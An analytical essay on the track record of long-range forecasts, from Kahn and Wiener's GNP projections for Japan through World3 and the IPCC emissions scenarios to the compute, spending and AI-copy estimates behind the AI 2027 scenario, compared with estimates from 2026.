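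The growth behind the projections had happened. As Howard (2012) recounts, Prime Minister Hayato Ikeda declared in 1960 that Japan would double its GNP by 1970, relying on a government plan that assumed a very high rate of saving. Sceptics scoffed, but Japan tripled it. Doubling GNP in ten years takes growth of 7.2 per cent a year, and tripling it takes 11.6 per cent.

Whether and when Japan's GNP overtakes America's depends largely on how long such a rate lasts. The 1967 article's figures imply a Japanese GNP of at most about 100 billion dollars in the mid-1960s, a seventh of America's. If the American economy grows at 4 per cent a year, Japan overtakes it in 1999 by growing at 10 per cent, in 2016 at 8 per cent and in 2066 at 6 per cent. At 4 per cent it never does. Growth of 6 per cent would still have been a remarkable success, but it would not have supported Kahn's book about Japan as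 the world's largest economy around 2000.

Japan's growth fell from about 10 per cent a year in the 1960s to between 4 and 5 per cent in the next two decades, and to little more than 1 per cent in the 1990s. Using World Bank data, The Globalist's *The U.S.-China Race* shows Japanese output rising from 37 per cent of American output in 1960 to 78 per cent in 1991, then falling to 63 per cent by 2000. Japan gained on the United States by an average of 2.4 per cent a year between 1960 and 1991, but that average was misleading because so much of the catching up came early. Extending it from 1991 would have put Japan in first place in about 2001, almost exactly on Kahn's schedule.

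For a while the forecast looked even better. The Los Angeles Times (1995) called it "remarkably close to fruition", because at that week's exchange rate Japan's 1994 GDP was 83 per cent of America's, up from a third in 1985. But a dollar had bought 240 yen in 1985 and bought fewer than 84 by that week in 1995. At the old rate, Japan's 1994 GDP would have been only about 29 per cent of America's, so the whole apparent gain came from the currency. In September 2000 the Congressional Research Service's *Economic Indicators* (2000) ranked the United States first in total GNP, but tenth in GNP per head at market exchange rates and fourth after adjustment for purchasing power.

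In *Hudson Standard World #1*, Kahn and Martel (1974) no longer expected Japan to pass the United States in total GNP, though they allowed that it could. They now expected it to pass the United States in GNP per head by 1985. This was a much smaller claim, because Japan had a little over half as many people and so needed only a little over half of America's GNP. At 1985 exchange rates it had a third, so it fell short.

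Kahn and Martel changed the story less than the figure. They still described the centre of economic and technological activity moving from the Mediterranean to north-west Europe, then to the North Atlantic, and finally to the Pacific Basin, where the leader might very well be Japan. The story had changed more by 1979, when Kirkus Reviews (1979) summarised Kahn's next book on Japan, written with Thomas Pepper, as the story of a country that had caught up with the West and lost heart. Kahn and Pepper urged Japan to become the first full post-industrial society and still considered further growth likely. The growth rate passes the test of order because it came from a record older than the book, the test of use because compounding it produces the overtaking date, and the test of exclusion because a lower rate would rule out that date. The result on revision is mixed, because within four years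 Kahn had dropped "largest economy" but kept "leading power of the Pacific".

Japan's projected GNP also could not show what the country would do with its wealth. The *Time* review reports that Kahn expected Japanese hostility to the military and to nuclear weapons to fade, and says he was probably right. Japan became rich enough to build nuclear weapons but did not. Matsusaki (1973), in *Kahn, Hermann, L'Ascension japonaise, Naissance d'un super-État*, a review of the French edition, objected that the book relied too much on GNP as a measure of the quality of life. Matsusaki also noted that one short-term forecast had failed within two years: Kahn had expected the yen to rise in a decade or two but not immediately, and the United States then forced a revaluation twice. Matsusaki attributed the error to Kahn's focus mainly on Japanese domestic politics.

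In Kahn's defence, Matsusaki also pointed out that the book presents Japan's overtaking of the United States as a set of conditional probabilities, which depend on events that Japan did not control. Kahn also did better by extending the trend than others did by relying on expertise. The economist Robert Fogel writes in *Reconsidering Expectations of Economic Growth after World War II* that economists had not foreseen the extraordinary growth of East and Southeast Asia.

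### Eight futures with one set of figures

In Kahn and Wiener's 1967 article, all eight variations reuse the growth of the Standard World. If GNP limited what could happen in a scenario, each alternative future should have had its own figures. These would have been easy to calculate. If disorder cuts annual growth from 4 per cent to 3 per cent, the economy of 2000 is 29 per cent smaller. A reduction of that size would drop Japan a class, because it needed growth of over 4 per cent a head to count as post-industrial. The disorderly world would then have had a different list of rich countries, and perhaps different alliances.

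### Nisbet on trends and history

The sociologist Robert Nisbet (1968) objected to the whole practice of forecasting in *The Year 2000 and All That*, an essay in *Commentary*. At least four books on the year 2000 had appeared in twelve months, and there were now institutes whose main business was prediction. Nisbet argued that extending a trend forward does not show how history will go. In his view, the changes that matter come from unforeseen events and exceptional people, including prophets, maniacs and geniuses, and none of these can be predicted from a time series.

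Kahn and Wiener's political geography supports his point. Their table for 2000 gives the Soviet Union 350 million people and an early post-industrial economy, and the Kirkus reviewer noted that the book has East Germany surviving and gaining legitimacy. Neither state existed in 2000, so we can't ask whether the growth rates in these rows were right.

Kahn and Wiener's answer was that they had left such upsets out on purpose. Kahn and Martel later called their own surprise-free projection "a heuristic device" and a framework for bringing out disagreements. They wrote that they would not be surprised if things went differently, but would be much less surprised if things went roughly as described. They were therefore still treating the baseline as the most likely course. In his Tufts lecture, Kahn went further and claimed to be following trends in Western culture that went back nearly a thousand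 years. On that scale he did not much distinguish the ebbs from the flows, though he added that "if you're caught in one you'll notice it."

Nisbet's objection has less force against totals. The oil shocks, the fall of Saigon and the end of the Soviet Union all came between 1967 and 2000, yet American GNP still ended up inside the ellipse and world population came within 6 per cent of the projection. But a reader can't learn the history from those totals, and most of Kahn and Wiener's prose is about history.

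### Ascher on assumptions and method

In *Forecasting* (1978), the political scientist William Ascher compared several decades of American forecasts, on subjects from population and the economy to energy and transport, with what happened. He found that a forecast's core assumptions mattered much more to its accuracy than the sophistication of its method. Forecasters also tended to keep using assumptions after they had become outdated, which Ascher called "assumption drag".

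In his paper, Keyfitz started with 4.0 billion people in 1975, let the growth rate fall in a straight line from 1.8 per cent to zero by 2050, and got 5.8 billion for 2000. When he treated rich and poor countries separately, he got 6.1 billion. The UN's far more elaborate calculation gave 6.25 billion. He also mentioned experiments in which projections that ignored people's ages were as accurate ten or fifteen years ahead as projections that included them.

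Ascher's findings suggest that replacing compound growth with a proper economic model, as Kahn and Wiener's critics wanted, would probably not have helped. The whole error in their projection of American GNP came from using a growth rate of about 5 per cent when 3.3 would have been right. They also stated the assumption behind their optimism, that governments had learned to keep economies growing, so a reader in 1967 could reject it.

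The assumption was hard to give up even after it had been found. In September 1974, less than a year after the first oil shock, Kahn and Martel expected world growth to slow eventually because of affluence and smaller families rather than shortages, but not until after 1985. Until then, they thought growth might rise from its post-war average of 5 per cent to perhaps 6, barring an extreme depression or a long recession. It averaged about 3 per cent over the following decade.

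## World models and quantified storylines after 1972

Kahn and Wiener chose a growth rate for each economy and kept it constant to 2000. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows et al., 1972) instead used a computer model, World3, which recalculates growth at every step from how population, industry, food, resources and pollution affect one another. The model produces a storyline in which the world economy expands into the twenty-first century and then collapses.

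*Computation and the Human Predicament* (Hayes 2012, American Scientist) recounts the model's origins. Jay Forrester, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had studied why companies go through waves of hiring and layoffs. He blamed managers who responded too late or too strongly to changes in sales, and he named his method *system dynamics*. In 1970 he attended a meeting of the Club of Rome, a loose network of people worried about global problems. He sketched a model of the world on the flight home and had a working version a few weeks later. Forrester published one version in *World Dynamics* (1971), and a team under Dennis Meadows at MIT developed World3 from it.

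### How World3 produces a collapse

World3's main quantities are population, industrial capital (factories and machines), food, non-renewable resources and persistent pollution. Two feedback loops drive growth. A larger population has more children, and more factories produce more machines for further factories. Deaths and worn-out machinery counteract this growth. AI takeoff models contain a similar feedback loop, in which AI systems speed up the research that improves them.

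Resources end the growth in the *standard run*, which assumes that the relationships of the past continue without major change. World3 treats all non-renewable resources as one finite stock. As the best deposits run out, industry needs a larger share of its capital to extract what remains. In a simplified version, industrial capital grows each year by

$$\frac{s(1-f)}{v}-\delta.$$

Here $f$ is the share of capital that industry uses to obtain resources, $v$ is the capital needed for one unit of yearly output, $s$ is the share of output that goes into new capital, and $\delta$ is the share of capital that wears out each year. With illustrative values of 3 for $v$, 30 per cent for $s$ and 7 per cent for $\delta$, capital grows by 2.5 per cent a year when $f$ is 5 per cent, stops growing when $f$ reaches 30 per cent, and shrinks by 2 per cent a year when $f$ is 50 per cent.

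Population doesn't adjust to this at once. Parents may go on having large families for a generation after conditions change, and a young population keeps growing as its children become parents. Pollution can also take decades to cause harm. Suppose the Earth can feed 8 billion people and population grows by 2 per cent a year. If growth stops twenty-five years after population passes that limit, there will be 13.1 billion people, and population must fall by nearly 40 per cent to return to 8 billion. If the extra people have worn out farmland, it must fall below that. System modellers call this pattern *overshoot*.

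In the standard run, industrial output per head peaks early in the twenty-first century. Population keeps rising for some decades, then falls as shortages of food and medical care raise the death rate. According to the online encyclopedia EncycloReader, persistent pollution peaks in 2035 at eleven times its 1970s level.

Meadows and colleagues called such results predictions "only in the most limited sense of the word". Their 1992 sequel, *Beyond the Limits*, describes collapse within a few decades as the most likely result if the world system does not change significantly. Both statements are projections, though the second is easy to read as a forecast.

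According to Science for the People's *The Limits to Capitalist Growth*, the team tested World3 against the past by starting it with figures for 1900 and revising its structure until it reproduced developments up to 1970 reasonably well. A fit obtained this way is weaker evidence than a match with data the modellers had not used.

World3 also works with world averages, so no run could show a famine in Asia alongside plenty in Europe. The Office of Technology Assessment, an agency of the US Congress, compared it with four other global models and listed it as the only one with a single region. The World Integrated Model, which followed in 1974, had ten regions.

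### One-off gains and continuing progress

Meadows and colleagues changed several assumptions themselves, and growth still ended before 2100 each time.

| Change to the standard run | Main cause of the decline |
|---|---|
| None | Shortage of resources |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Plentiful resources and much cleaner industry | Shortage of food |
| The same, with twice the farm yields | Pollution |
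| The same, with fully effective birth control | Resources, pollution and food together |

The run with twice the resources still ends in collapse, but the cause is pollution instead of resource depletion, because industry pollutes more when it has more resources to use. The model reaches a lasting balance only in runs where people deliberately stop the growth of both population and capital and also use fewer resources.

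The book's arithmetic for a single metal shows why a larger stock helps so little. If known reserves would last $s$ years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a rate $r$, they will last

$$T=\frac{\ln(rs+1)}{r}$$

years. Known reserves of chromium would have lasted 420 years at the rate of use around 1970. With use growing by 2.6 per cent a year, they would last 95 years. Five times as much chromium would last 154 years, so a fivefold increase in the stock adds only 59 years.

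Changing $r$ can have a much larger effect. If better methods reduce chromium use by about 0.24 per cent a year or more, the original stock never runs out. This requires savings per unit of output to outpace the growth of output indefinitely, which is a strong assumption. A larger initial stock cannot replace this assumption about technology.

In *Models of doom* (1973), Cole and colleagues at the University of Sussex changed the world models so that discovery and recycling added to usable resources every year, and pollution control and farming kept improving too. Continuing improvements of roughly one or two per cent a year could postpone the collapse indefinitely. Several areas had to improve at once, because if only one did, limits in the others still ended growth.

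Their book included a reply from the *Limits* team, who objected that the Sussex runs had in effect assumed the physical limits away. New technologies cost money, take time to spread and have side effects, and the Sussex runs left out all three by assuming free progress every year. This is a fair criticism, but the standard run's assumption that progress would add nothing beyond past relationships also needed defending. The two groups disagreed about how long improvement could continue, and neither set of runs measured that.

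The economist William Nordhaus criticized Forrester's *World Dynamics* model in a 1973 article subtitled "Measurement without Data", objecting that Forrester had not estimated the model's relationships from data. Population growth in the model increased with living standards, for example, although birth rates in rich countries had fallen. The model also assumed no continuing technical progress and no way for people to replace scarce resources with capital or other materials. When Nordhaus changed these assumptions, the model no longer projected a collapse.

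Forrester, Low and Mass (1974), in *The debate on World dynamics*, replied that Nordhaus had misread the population equations. They said he had compared a single relationship in the model with historical data that reflected many influences. Food, crowding and pollution also affect births and deaths in the model, so its total population growth need not follow the one curve he had criticised. The reply answers his criticism of the population equations better than his criticism that the model omits technical progress, because that omission does not depend on how the birth equations are read.

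Resources' *Limits to the Growth Debate*, looking back after four years, criticised both the neglect of prices and the data on resources. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers recycle it or switch to aluminium. World3 has no such market, though its rising cost of extraction covers part of the effect. A defender of system dynamics argued on the website Resilience that economists are too quick to expect smooth adjustment and that real systems can crash.

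In an interview printed in *Debate sobre el crecimiento*, Nordhaus said the modellers' real contribution was trying to make explicit and quantitative what people had grasped only impressionistically. Critics could change one assumption and rerun the model, which they could not do with a purely verbal prophecy.

In Meadows, Richardson and Bruckmann (1982), *Groping in the dark*, Donella Meadows expressed great confidence in World3's basic conclusion that the world system was unstable, and a little less in the structure of the model's loops. She had only mixed confidence in the numerical parameters, some of which were guesses. But the Sussex result depended on whether technology improves once or continuously, which is a question about structure.

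Herrington (2022), in *The Limits to Growth model*, calls the work "still prescient". She found that two World3 runs fitted the record best. One has twice the original resources and ends in collapse, while the other has rapid technical progress and a much milder decline. The two runs stay close until about 2020, so a good fit up to then does little to show which ending to expect.

### The opposite story from S-shaped curves

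Kahn, William Brown and Leon Martel described a future of abundance in *The Next 200 Years* (1976). They expected economic growth to continue well into the twenty-first century and then level off worldwide. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Optimism Qualified* (1976) quotes their description of pollution, food, energy and population growth as "transitory issues of a transitory era".

They projected that world population would grow from about 4.1 billion in 1976 to about 15 billion in 2176, and average income from 1,300 dollars to 20,000 dollars. World output would grow fifty-five-fold, from 5.5 trillion dollars to 300 trillion. Over two centuries, that is an average of only 2 per cent a year, far below the rates in the 1967 projections.

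The simplest S-shaped curve is the *logistic*, in which a quantity $N$ grows at the rate

$$\frac{dN}{dt}=rN\left(1-\frac{N}{K}\right).$$

Growth is almost exponential while $N$ is small and slows as $N$ approaches the plateau $K$. Kahn and his co-authors expected growth to slow mainly because richer people would have fewer children and want less additional output. In World3, shortages and pollution stop growth after population and industry have exceeded sustainable levels.

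Records of early growth are of very little use for estimating $K$, the plateau of a logistic curve. If a population of 4.1 billion is growing at 1.9 per cent a year, logistic curves fitted with plateaus of 15 billion and 30 billion differ by only about 20 million people after ten years, well under one per cent. A modeller in 1976 therefore had to find reasons for the plateau outside the population record.

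Kahn later lowered his expectations. In *Introduction to World Economic Development*, he wrote that the Earth could in theory support ten times the population and one or two hundred times the output, but he thought population would probably stabilise at two or three times its current size and output at perhaps twenty or thirty times its current level. That is roughly half the output growth he had projected in 1976, though within the wide range he had allowed, and he still expected a rich and stable world.

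Kahn's plateau still ruled out endless exponential growth, but it didn't explain why growth would level off smoothly. If births respond to crowding only after a long delay, a population can overshoot even a logistic limit. Kahn's smooth curves and World3's collapse therefore rest on different assumptions about whether people adjust in time.

### Stories first, then several models

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* in 2000. A writing team composed four storylines, and six modelling teams turned them into forty scenarios. The A1 storyline describes rapid growth in a world of converging incomes. A2 describes a divided world whose population keeps growing. B1 has the same population as A1 but a cleaner, service-based economy, and B2 emphasises local solutions. The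 IPCC attached no probabilities to the scenarios.

An identity shows what a storyline must supply before a model can calculate emissions:

$$C = P \times G \times E \times F,$$

where $C$ is carbon emissions from energy, $P$ is population, $G$ is GDP per head, $E$ is energy used per unit of GDP and $F$ is carbon emitted per unit of energy. A sentence about "rapid growth and efficient technology" fits many values of these terms. If energy use per dollar falls by 1 per cent a year in one model and 1.5 per cent in another, emissions after a century differ by a factor of about 1.7, even if population, income and fuels are identical.

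The A1 storyline's illustrative scenarios share the same main assumptions about population and economic growth but differ in their energy sources. Cumulative carbon dioxide emissions from 1990 to 2100 are about 1,070 billion tonnes of carbon in the scenario that moves away from fossil fuels, 1,500 billion in the balanced one and 2,190 billion in the fossil-intensive one. The IPCC concluded that the structure of the energy system could change emissions about as much as all the other main driving forces combined.

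Emissions also varied widely within the other storylines. Different teams' B1 scenarios ranged from about 770 to 1,390 billion tonnes of carbon, and their A2 scenarios from about 1,350 to 1,940 billion. The highest B1 scenario therefore had slightly higher emissions than the lowest A2 scenario, even though the two storylines describe very different societies.

Differences between the models explain only part of this spread, because teams did not always use the same inputs. The IPCC found that twenty-nine of the forty scenarios had matching global and regional population figures, but only twelve also matched on GDP. Eleven matched on population, GDP and final energy use, or thirteen including the non-fossil A1 group. The IPCC acknowledged that turning storylines into numbers involved a high degree of uncertainty and subjective judgement by the modelling teams.

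*IPCC SRES revisited* recounts a dispute over how the scenarios measured GDP. Two critics, Castles and Henderson, objected that the scenarios compared countries at market exchange rates, the problem Russett had raised in 1968. They thought this made growth in poor countries too high. For example, the rich might have twenty times the income of the poor at exchange rates but only eight times in purchasing power. The same storyline, in which the ratio narrows to two within a century, would then require the poor to grow faster than the rich by about 2.3 percentage points a year at exchange rates but 1.4 in purchasing power. The reply defended the method as standard in the literature and pointed out that some of the scenarios did use purchasing power.

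Van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions*, calculated probability ranges for emissions within each storyline. The range for A2, for instance, shows how much emissions could vary if the world followed that storyline, but not how likely the world was to follow it.

The IPCC also restricted the scenarios before any team ran a model. It deliberately excluded explicit climate policies and catastrophic futures, such as large-scale economic or environmental collapse. The scenarios therefore could not include a collapse like the one in World3, even if a model's equations implied one.

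### Which assumptions fit together

The writing team had judged for itself which assumptions belonged in the same story. *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* (Schweizer and Kriegler, 2012) checked those judgements with a method called *cross-impact balance*. An analyst lists the factors in a story and the possible states of each, such as low, medium or high population, then scores how strongly each state of one factor encourages or discourages each state of another. A computer adds up the scores for a whole combination of states and checks whether they support one another.

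An invented scenario combines low education, high income and low population. High income adds 3 points to high education and takes 3 from low education, while low population likewise adds 1 and takes 1. High education therefore totals 4 points and low education minus 4. Because the scenario assumes low education, which has less support, its inconsistency score is 8, the difference between the two totals. Assuming high education instead would remove that mismatch. A scenario scores zero when every assumption in it has the most support.

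Schweizer and Kriegler scored every possible combination of the factors they had taken from the IPCC scenarios for consistency, including many that no team had made into a storyline. The four principal storylines varied widely in consistency, and the IPCC's set contained too few highly carbon-intensive futures. In her *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report*, Schweizer adds that such futures were perfectly consistent and remained so when she changed the judgements behind the scores. The non-fossil version of A1 became much more consistent when she strengthened the influence of environmental policy.

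Consistency scores do not measure probability. A combination with a poor score may describe a period of transition, and the scores come from experts' judgements. Kemp-Benedict (2012), in *Telling better stories*, still thought the method should be useful for building the next round of climate scenarios.

Events at first supported Schweizer and Kriegler's concern. *The new global growth path* (Sheehan 2008) estimated that world coal use would rise by nearly 60 per cent in the decade to 2010, and that carbon dioxide emissions from fuel would nearly double between 2000 and 2020 if policies did not change. Emissions rose by only about 40 per cent, partly because the pandemic cut energy use in 2020. By then solar and wind power had become so cheap that many climate researchers considered a century of rising coal use unlikely, even if the storyline behind it was consistent.

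The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, which succeeded the IPCC scenarios, have five storylines that differ in how hard it would be to cut emissions and to adapt to climate change. Demographers and economists supplied a common set of population and GDP projections, which several modelling teams used to calculate energy use and emissions. Without new climate policies, emissions in 2100 range from about 25 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to more than 120 billion. The lowest- and highest-emission pathways both describe a rich world of about 7 billion people, and differ mainly in how people live and what fuels they use.

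Schweizer and a colleague applied the consistency check while researchers were still designing these pathways. They used thirteen factors with three states each, which gives $3^{13}$, or about 1.6 million, combinations. The scores required 1,404 judgements. Among the thousand most consistent combinations, the quality of government was important to how well societies could adapt, but most energy models left it out. A writer who used only those models' variables could have missed one of the main causes in her story.

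Climate scenario writers could usually keep their storyline when the emissions changed. The World3 team had less freedom, because a different ending required different assumptions in the model, though changing a few was enough. With fixed stocks and only occasional improvements, growth ended in crisis unless people chose to stop it. Much the same equations supported a story closer to Kahn's if they assumed steady progress in resources, farming and pollution control.

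## Forecasts of compute, spending and output in AI scenarios

Kahn and Wiener based their projections on GNP because it limits what a country can afford. AI scenarios usually start from *compute*, the amount of calculation that a set of computer chips can do. A company needs compute to train an AI system, run copies of it and test its researchers' ideas, so a shortage slows all of this work. Compute is also easier to project than inventions because a handful of manufacturers make the most advanced parts, and both they and their biggest customers announce their plans a year or more ahead.

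The basic unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. A training run uses

$$C = N \times p \times u \times t$$

operations. Here $N$ is the number of chips, $p$ is each chip's top speed, $u$ is the fraction of that speed the company achieves in practice, and $t$ is the time in seconds. An H100 can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second. At 30 per cent of top speed, 100,000 of them do about $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations in four months, roughly the size Dean estimates for OpenAI's main training run of 2024.

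Dean adds up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, leaving out those less than about a quarter as efficient as an H100. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, uses a similar unit. Its *AI Chip Users* (2026) counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100-equivalents, because each can do about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100. Neither conversion accounts for how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory, which often matters more than arithmetic speed when a company runs a finished system.

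### Counting orders of magnitude

In *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) forecast AI progress by counting orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. According to the abstract in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's seminar announcement, *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), training compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of 3.2, and better algorithms add about as much again. Together they multiply "effective compute" by ten each year, or by 10,000 in the four years after GPT-4's release in 2023, with hardware contributing a factor of 100.

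Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and expected another jump of that size by 2027. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that AI models could then do the work of an AI researcher, and wrote that this required only "believing in straight lines on a graph". But the lines on his graph show effective compute, and a reader could accept them and still reject the step from compute to a researcher's abilities, which rests on the comparison with schoolchildren.

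In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated what the United States could build if it pooled its AI chips and spent about 244 billion dollars a year on them, the same share of GDP as the Apollo programme at its peak. They calculated that it could gather 27 million H100-equivalents and complete a training run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP by the end of 2027, which is 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute from hardware alone. They assumed ample money and political support, and were not predicting that such a project would happen.

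### How many chips the world can make

For *AI 2027*, Dean splits growth in the world's AI compute into two parts. Each year, chips become 1.35 times as efficient and manufacturers produce 1.65 times as much chip area. Multiplying the rates gives 2.23, which Dean rounds to 2.25. At that rate, the 10 million H100-equivalents of March 2025 become about 93 million by the end of 2027, which he rounds to 100 million.

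The growth factor of 1.35 a year continues a historical trend from Epoch AI. Dean checks it against Nvidia's plans. He expects the company's leading chip of 2027 to be six times as fast as the H100 with 2.4 times the area, which makes it 2.5 times as fast per unit of area. Three years of growth at 1.35 a year gives a factor of about 2.46.

Shortages of silicon wafers, advanced packaging or high-bandwidth memory could limit the number of chips. Wafers are plentiful, since in 2023 AI chips used at most 3 per cent of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them. High-bandwidth memory and the packaging that connects it to the processor are scarcer. Output of both grew about 2.5-fold in 2024, but the leading suppliers were planning for growth of only about 1.6-fold a year. Dean expects them to double capacity each year instead. He then divides by 1.2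 because newer chips are harder to make, so the number of chips grows about 1.65-fold a year.

Dean's doubling and his 1.2 allowance for difficulty are both judgements, and together they give almost the same rate as the suppliers had announced. Without the allowance, world compute would grow 2.7-fold a year and pass 150 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. With the suppliers' rate of 1.6, it would reach about 83 million.

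| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made during the year (million H100-equivalents) | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Total available at year's end (million) | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |
| Power needed by AI data centres (gigawatts) | 9 | 15 | 29 | 62 |
| Spending on AI data centres (billion dollars) | 270 | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Dean expects growth in chip production to slow after about 2027, from a factor of 1.65 a year to about 1.25. By then, AI chips would use so much of TSMC's advanced capacity that he expects the supply of wafers to limit production.

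### One company's share

Dean models OpenBrain, the story's fictional leading company, on OpenAI. He estimates that OpenAI had 460,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, about 5 per cent of the world's total, and projects that the leading company will have 15 to 20 per cent by the end of 2027. Its share would therefore grow about 1.5-fold a year. Since he projects that the world's total will grow 2.25-fold a year, the leader's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year, or about 40-fold over three years.

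Dean's estimate that a leading AI company's share of the world's compute will grow 1.5-fold a year is based on guesses about business strategy, not on the supply chain. He expects investors to back the leading companies and smaller buyers to lose out, and he expects Google to go from using about 30 per cent of its AI chips for its most advanced systems to using 90 per cent. These guesses are reasonable, but the growth cannot continue for long. At that rate, a company with 20 per cent of the world's compute would own all of it within four years.

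The plot of *AI 2027* depends more on how compute is divided than on the world total. China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute in the story, and its leading company, DeepCent, works at half OpenBrain's pace in August 2027, mainly because it has fewer chips. This gives the Chinese government a reason to steal an American system and later to consider moving against Taiwan. American officials draw up a plan to seize other companies' data centres, which would raise OpenBrain's share from 20 to 50 per cent. Berg and Ho estimated that consolidation would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five, more than the story assumes.

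### From chips to training runs, copies, power and revenue

Dean uses the totals to calculate the compute for a training run. While OpenBrain trains Agent-2, from April 2026 to March 2027, the world has an average of 38 million H100-equivalents. OpenBrain has 14 per cent of them and uses 36 per cent of its share for training, which is about 1.9 million. Running for a year at 30 per cent of top speed, these perform about $2 \times 10^{28}$ operations, a thousand times GPT-4's training compute. The forecast gives the same figure, which therefore passes the test of use.

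Dean needs more steps to estimate the number of AI copies. He assumes that a system trained this way has about 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. He multiplies an estimated 200 billion for the earlier GPT-4o by the square root of 1,000, which gives 6.3 trillion, and rounds up. OpenBrain runs the system on a chip that did not exist in 2025, with 17.8 terabytes of memory. The model fills 5 terabytes, and 11 more hold the working memory of 440 copies. To produce the next token (a word or part of one) for every copy, the chip has to read all 16 terabytes. It can read 720 terabytes a second, so each copy produces 45 tokens a second.

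A thousand of these chips can therefore run 440,000 copies at that speed. If OpenBrain instead spreads each model over ten chips and runs only ten copies on them, it gets 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. For early 2027, Dean chooses a point between these extremes, with 300,000 copies on 4,000 chips. The story makes a different choice on much the same trade-off between number and speed, with 200,000 faster copies.

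The forecast's summary has OpenBrain running a million superintelligent copies at fifty times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. The detailed table has 600,000 copies running at 430 tokens a second, or roughly thirty-two times human speed at three quarters of a word per token. The summary therefore implies about two and a half times as much total thinking as the table it should be based on.

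Dean expects the power needed per H100-equivalent to fall from 1,000 watts in 2024 to 550 in 2027, so the leading company needs about 10 gigawatts and AI worldwide about 60. For revenue, he starts with OpenAI's 1 billion dollars in 2023 and 4 billion in 2024 and assumes that growth slows gradually, which gives 14 billion in 2025, 45 billion in 2026 and 140 billion in 2027. In the story itself, revenue in 2026 is 35 billion dollars and AI uses 38 gigawatts worldwide, compared with 45 billion and 29 gigawatts in the supplement.

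### How far the forecast depends on the story

Dean calls his estimates of world production and company shares "relatively informed and independent" of the *AI 2027* scenario. He considers the rest far more conditional on the rapid progress in the story, including how OpenBrain uses its compute, how many AI researchers it runs, and its training runs, finances and power. Yet only the section on usage is labelled a best guess, while those on AI copies and finances are both labelled "informed forecast".

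The two gradings are compatible because a calculation about memory can be well informed and still depend on the scenario's plot. For example, OpenBrain's best model shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027 only because AI researchers are improving the algorithms very quickly.

The part that Dean calls independent also depends on the story, but only slightly. He raises the efficiency of chips made in 2027 from 2.2 times the H100's to 2.4, because he expects AI systems to help design them. Without that help, manufacturers would make 55 million H100-equivalents that year instead of 60 million, and the world total would be 95 million. The companies' shares of the total depend on the story more, because Dean assumes that AI developers will soon be earning tens of billions of dollars a year, which they can do only if their products keep getting much better.

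### The record by 2026

| | Projected in April 2025 | Estimated in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World AI compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | 20 million sold, 12 to 16 million in operation |
| OpenAI's compute, end of 2024 | 460,000 | 386,000 |
| OpenAI's compute, end of 2025 | about 1.6 million | 1.7 million |
| OpenAI's share, around the end of 2025 | 9 per cent | 10 to 15 per cent |
| World spending on AI data centres, 2026 | $600 billion | nearly $1 trillion a year |
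| OpenAI's spending on compute, 2026 | $40 billion | about $50 billion |

The estimates come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) and *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The projected 1.6 million is Dean's figure for 2024 multiplied by his growth rate of 3.4.

Dean's world total of 18 million looks very accurate, but that depends on whether one counts chips sold or chips in operation. Chips take months to install, so the number in operation lags behind the number sold, and his figure lies between the two. Growth was also faster than he expected. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, which implies that fewer than 7 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2024, against Dean's 8.5 million. His starting figure was too high and his growth rate too low. These errors nearly cancelled out by the end of 2025, but they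 will not keep doing so. From 20 million chips sold by then, growth of 2.25-fold a year gives about 100 million at the end of 2027, as he projected, while another two years of tripling would give 180 million.

OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years, or fourfold a year. Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for December 2025 is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents, and Dean's projection falls well inside it. *AI 2027* itself projected more compute. A note by Kokotajlo and Lifland gives OpenBrain 2.5 million H100s and 2 gigawatts of power in late 2025. OpenAI ended the year with nearly that much power, 1.9 gigawatts, but about 30 per cent fewer chips, counted in H100-equivalents.

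It is less clear whether OpenAI was the leader. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had an estimated 1.58 million H100-equivalents (range 1.0 to 2.5 million). The range is wide because Google, which owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, rents much of it to other companies and uses some for purposes such as recommending videos. Counting only the chips each company owns would put Google far ahead of OpenAI, which rents nearly all of the chips it uses.

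The usage estimates, which Dean trusted least, were less accurate. He estimated that the leading company would use 68 per cent of its compute in 2025 for training and other internal work and 30 per cent for serving customers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and running its products.

Spending figures are even harder to compare because they cover different things. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta announced about 320 billion dollars of investment for 2025, but Dean counted only 183 billion of that as AI servers. The rest covers buildings, power equipment and everything else the companies invest in. *AI 2027* puts "global AI capex" at 1 trillion dollars in late 2026, close to Epoch AI's figure for investment in that year alone. But the scenario's figure is the cost of all the AI compute then in use, including chips from earlier years, so actual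 spending in 2026 was well above the forecast.

Individual companies also made choices that no supply model could have predicted. Dean forecast that the share held by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would rise from 2 per cent to 12 per cent by 2027. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its entire first data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to its competitor Anthropic.

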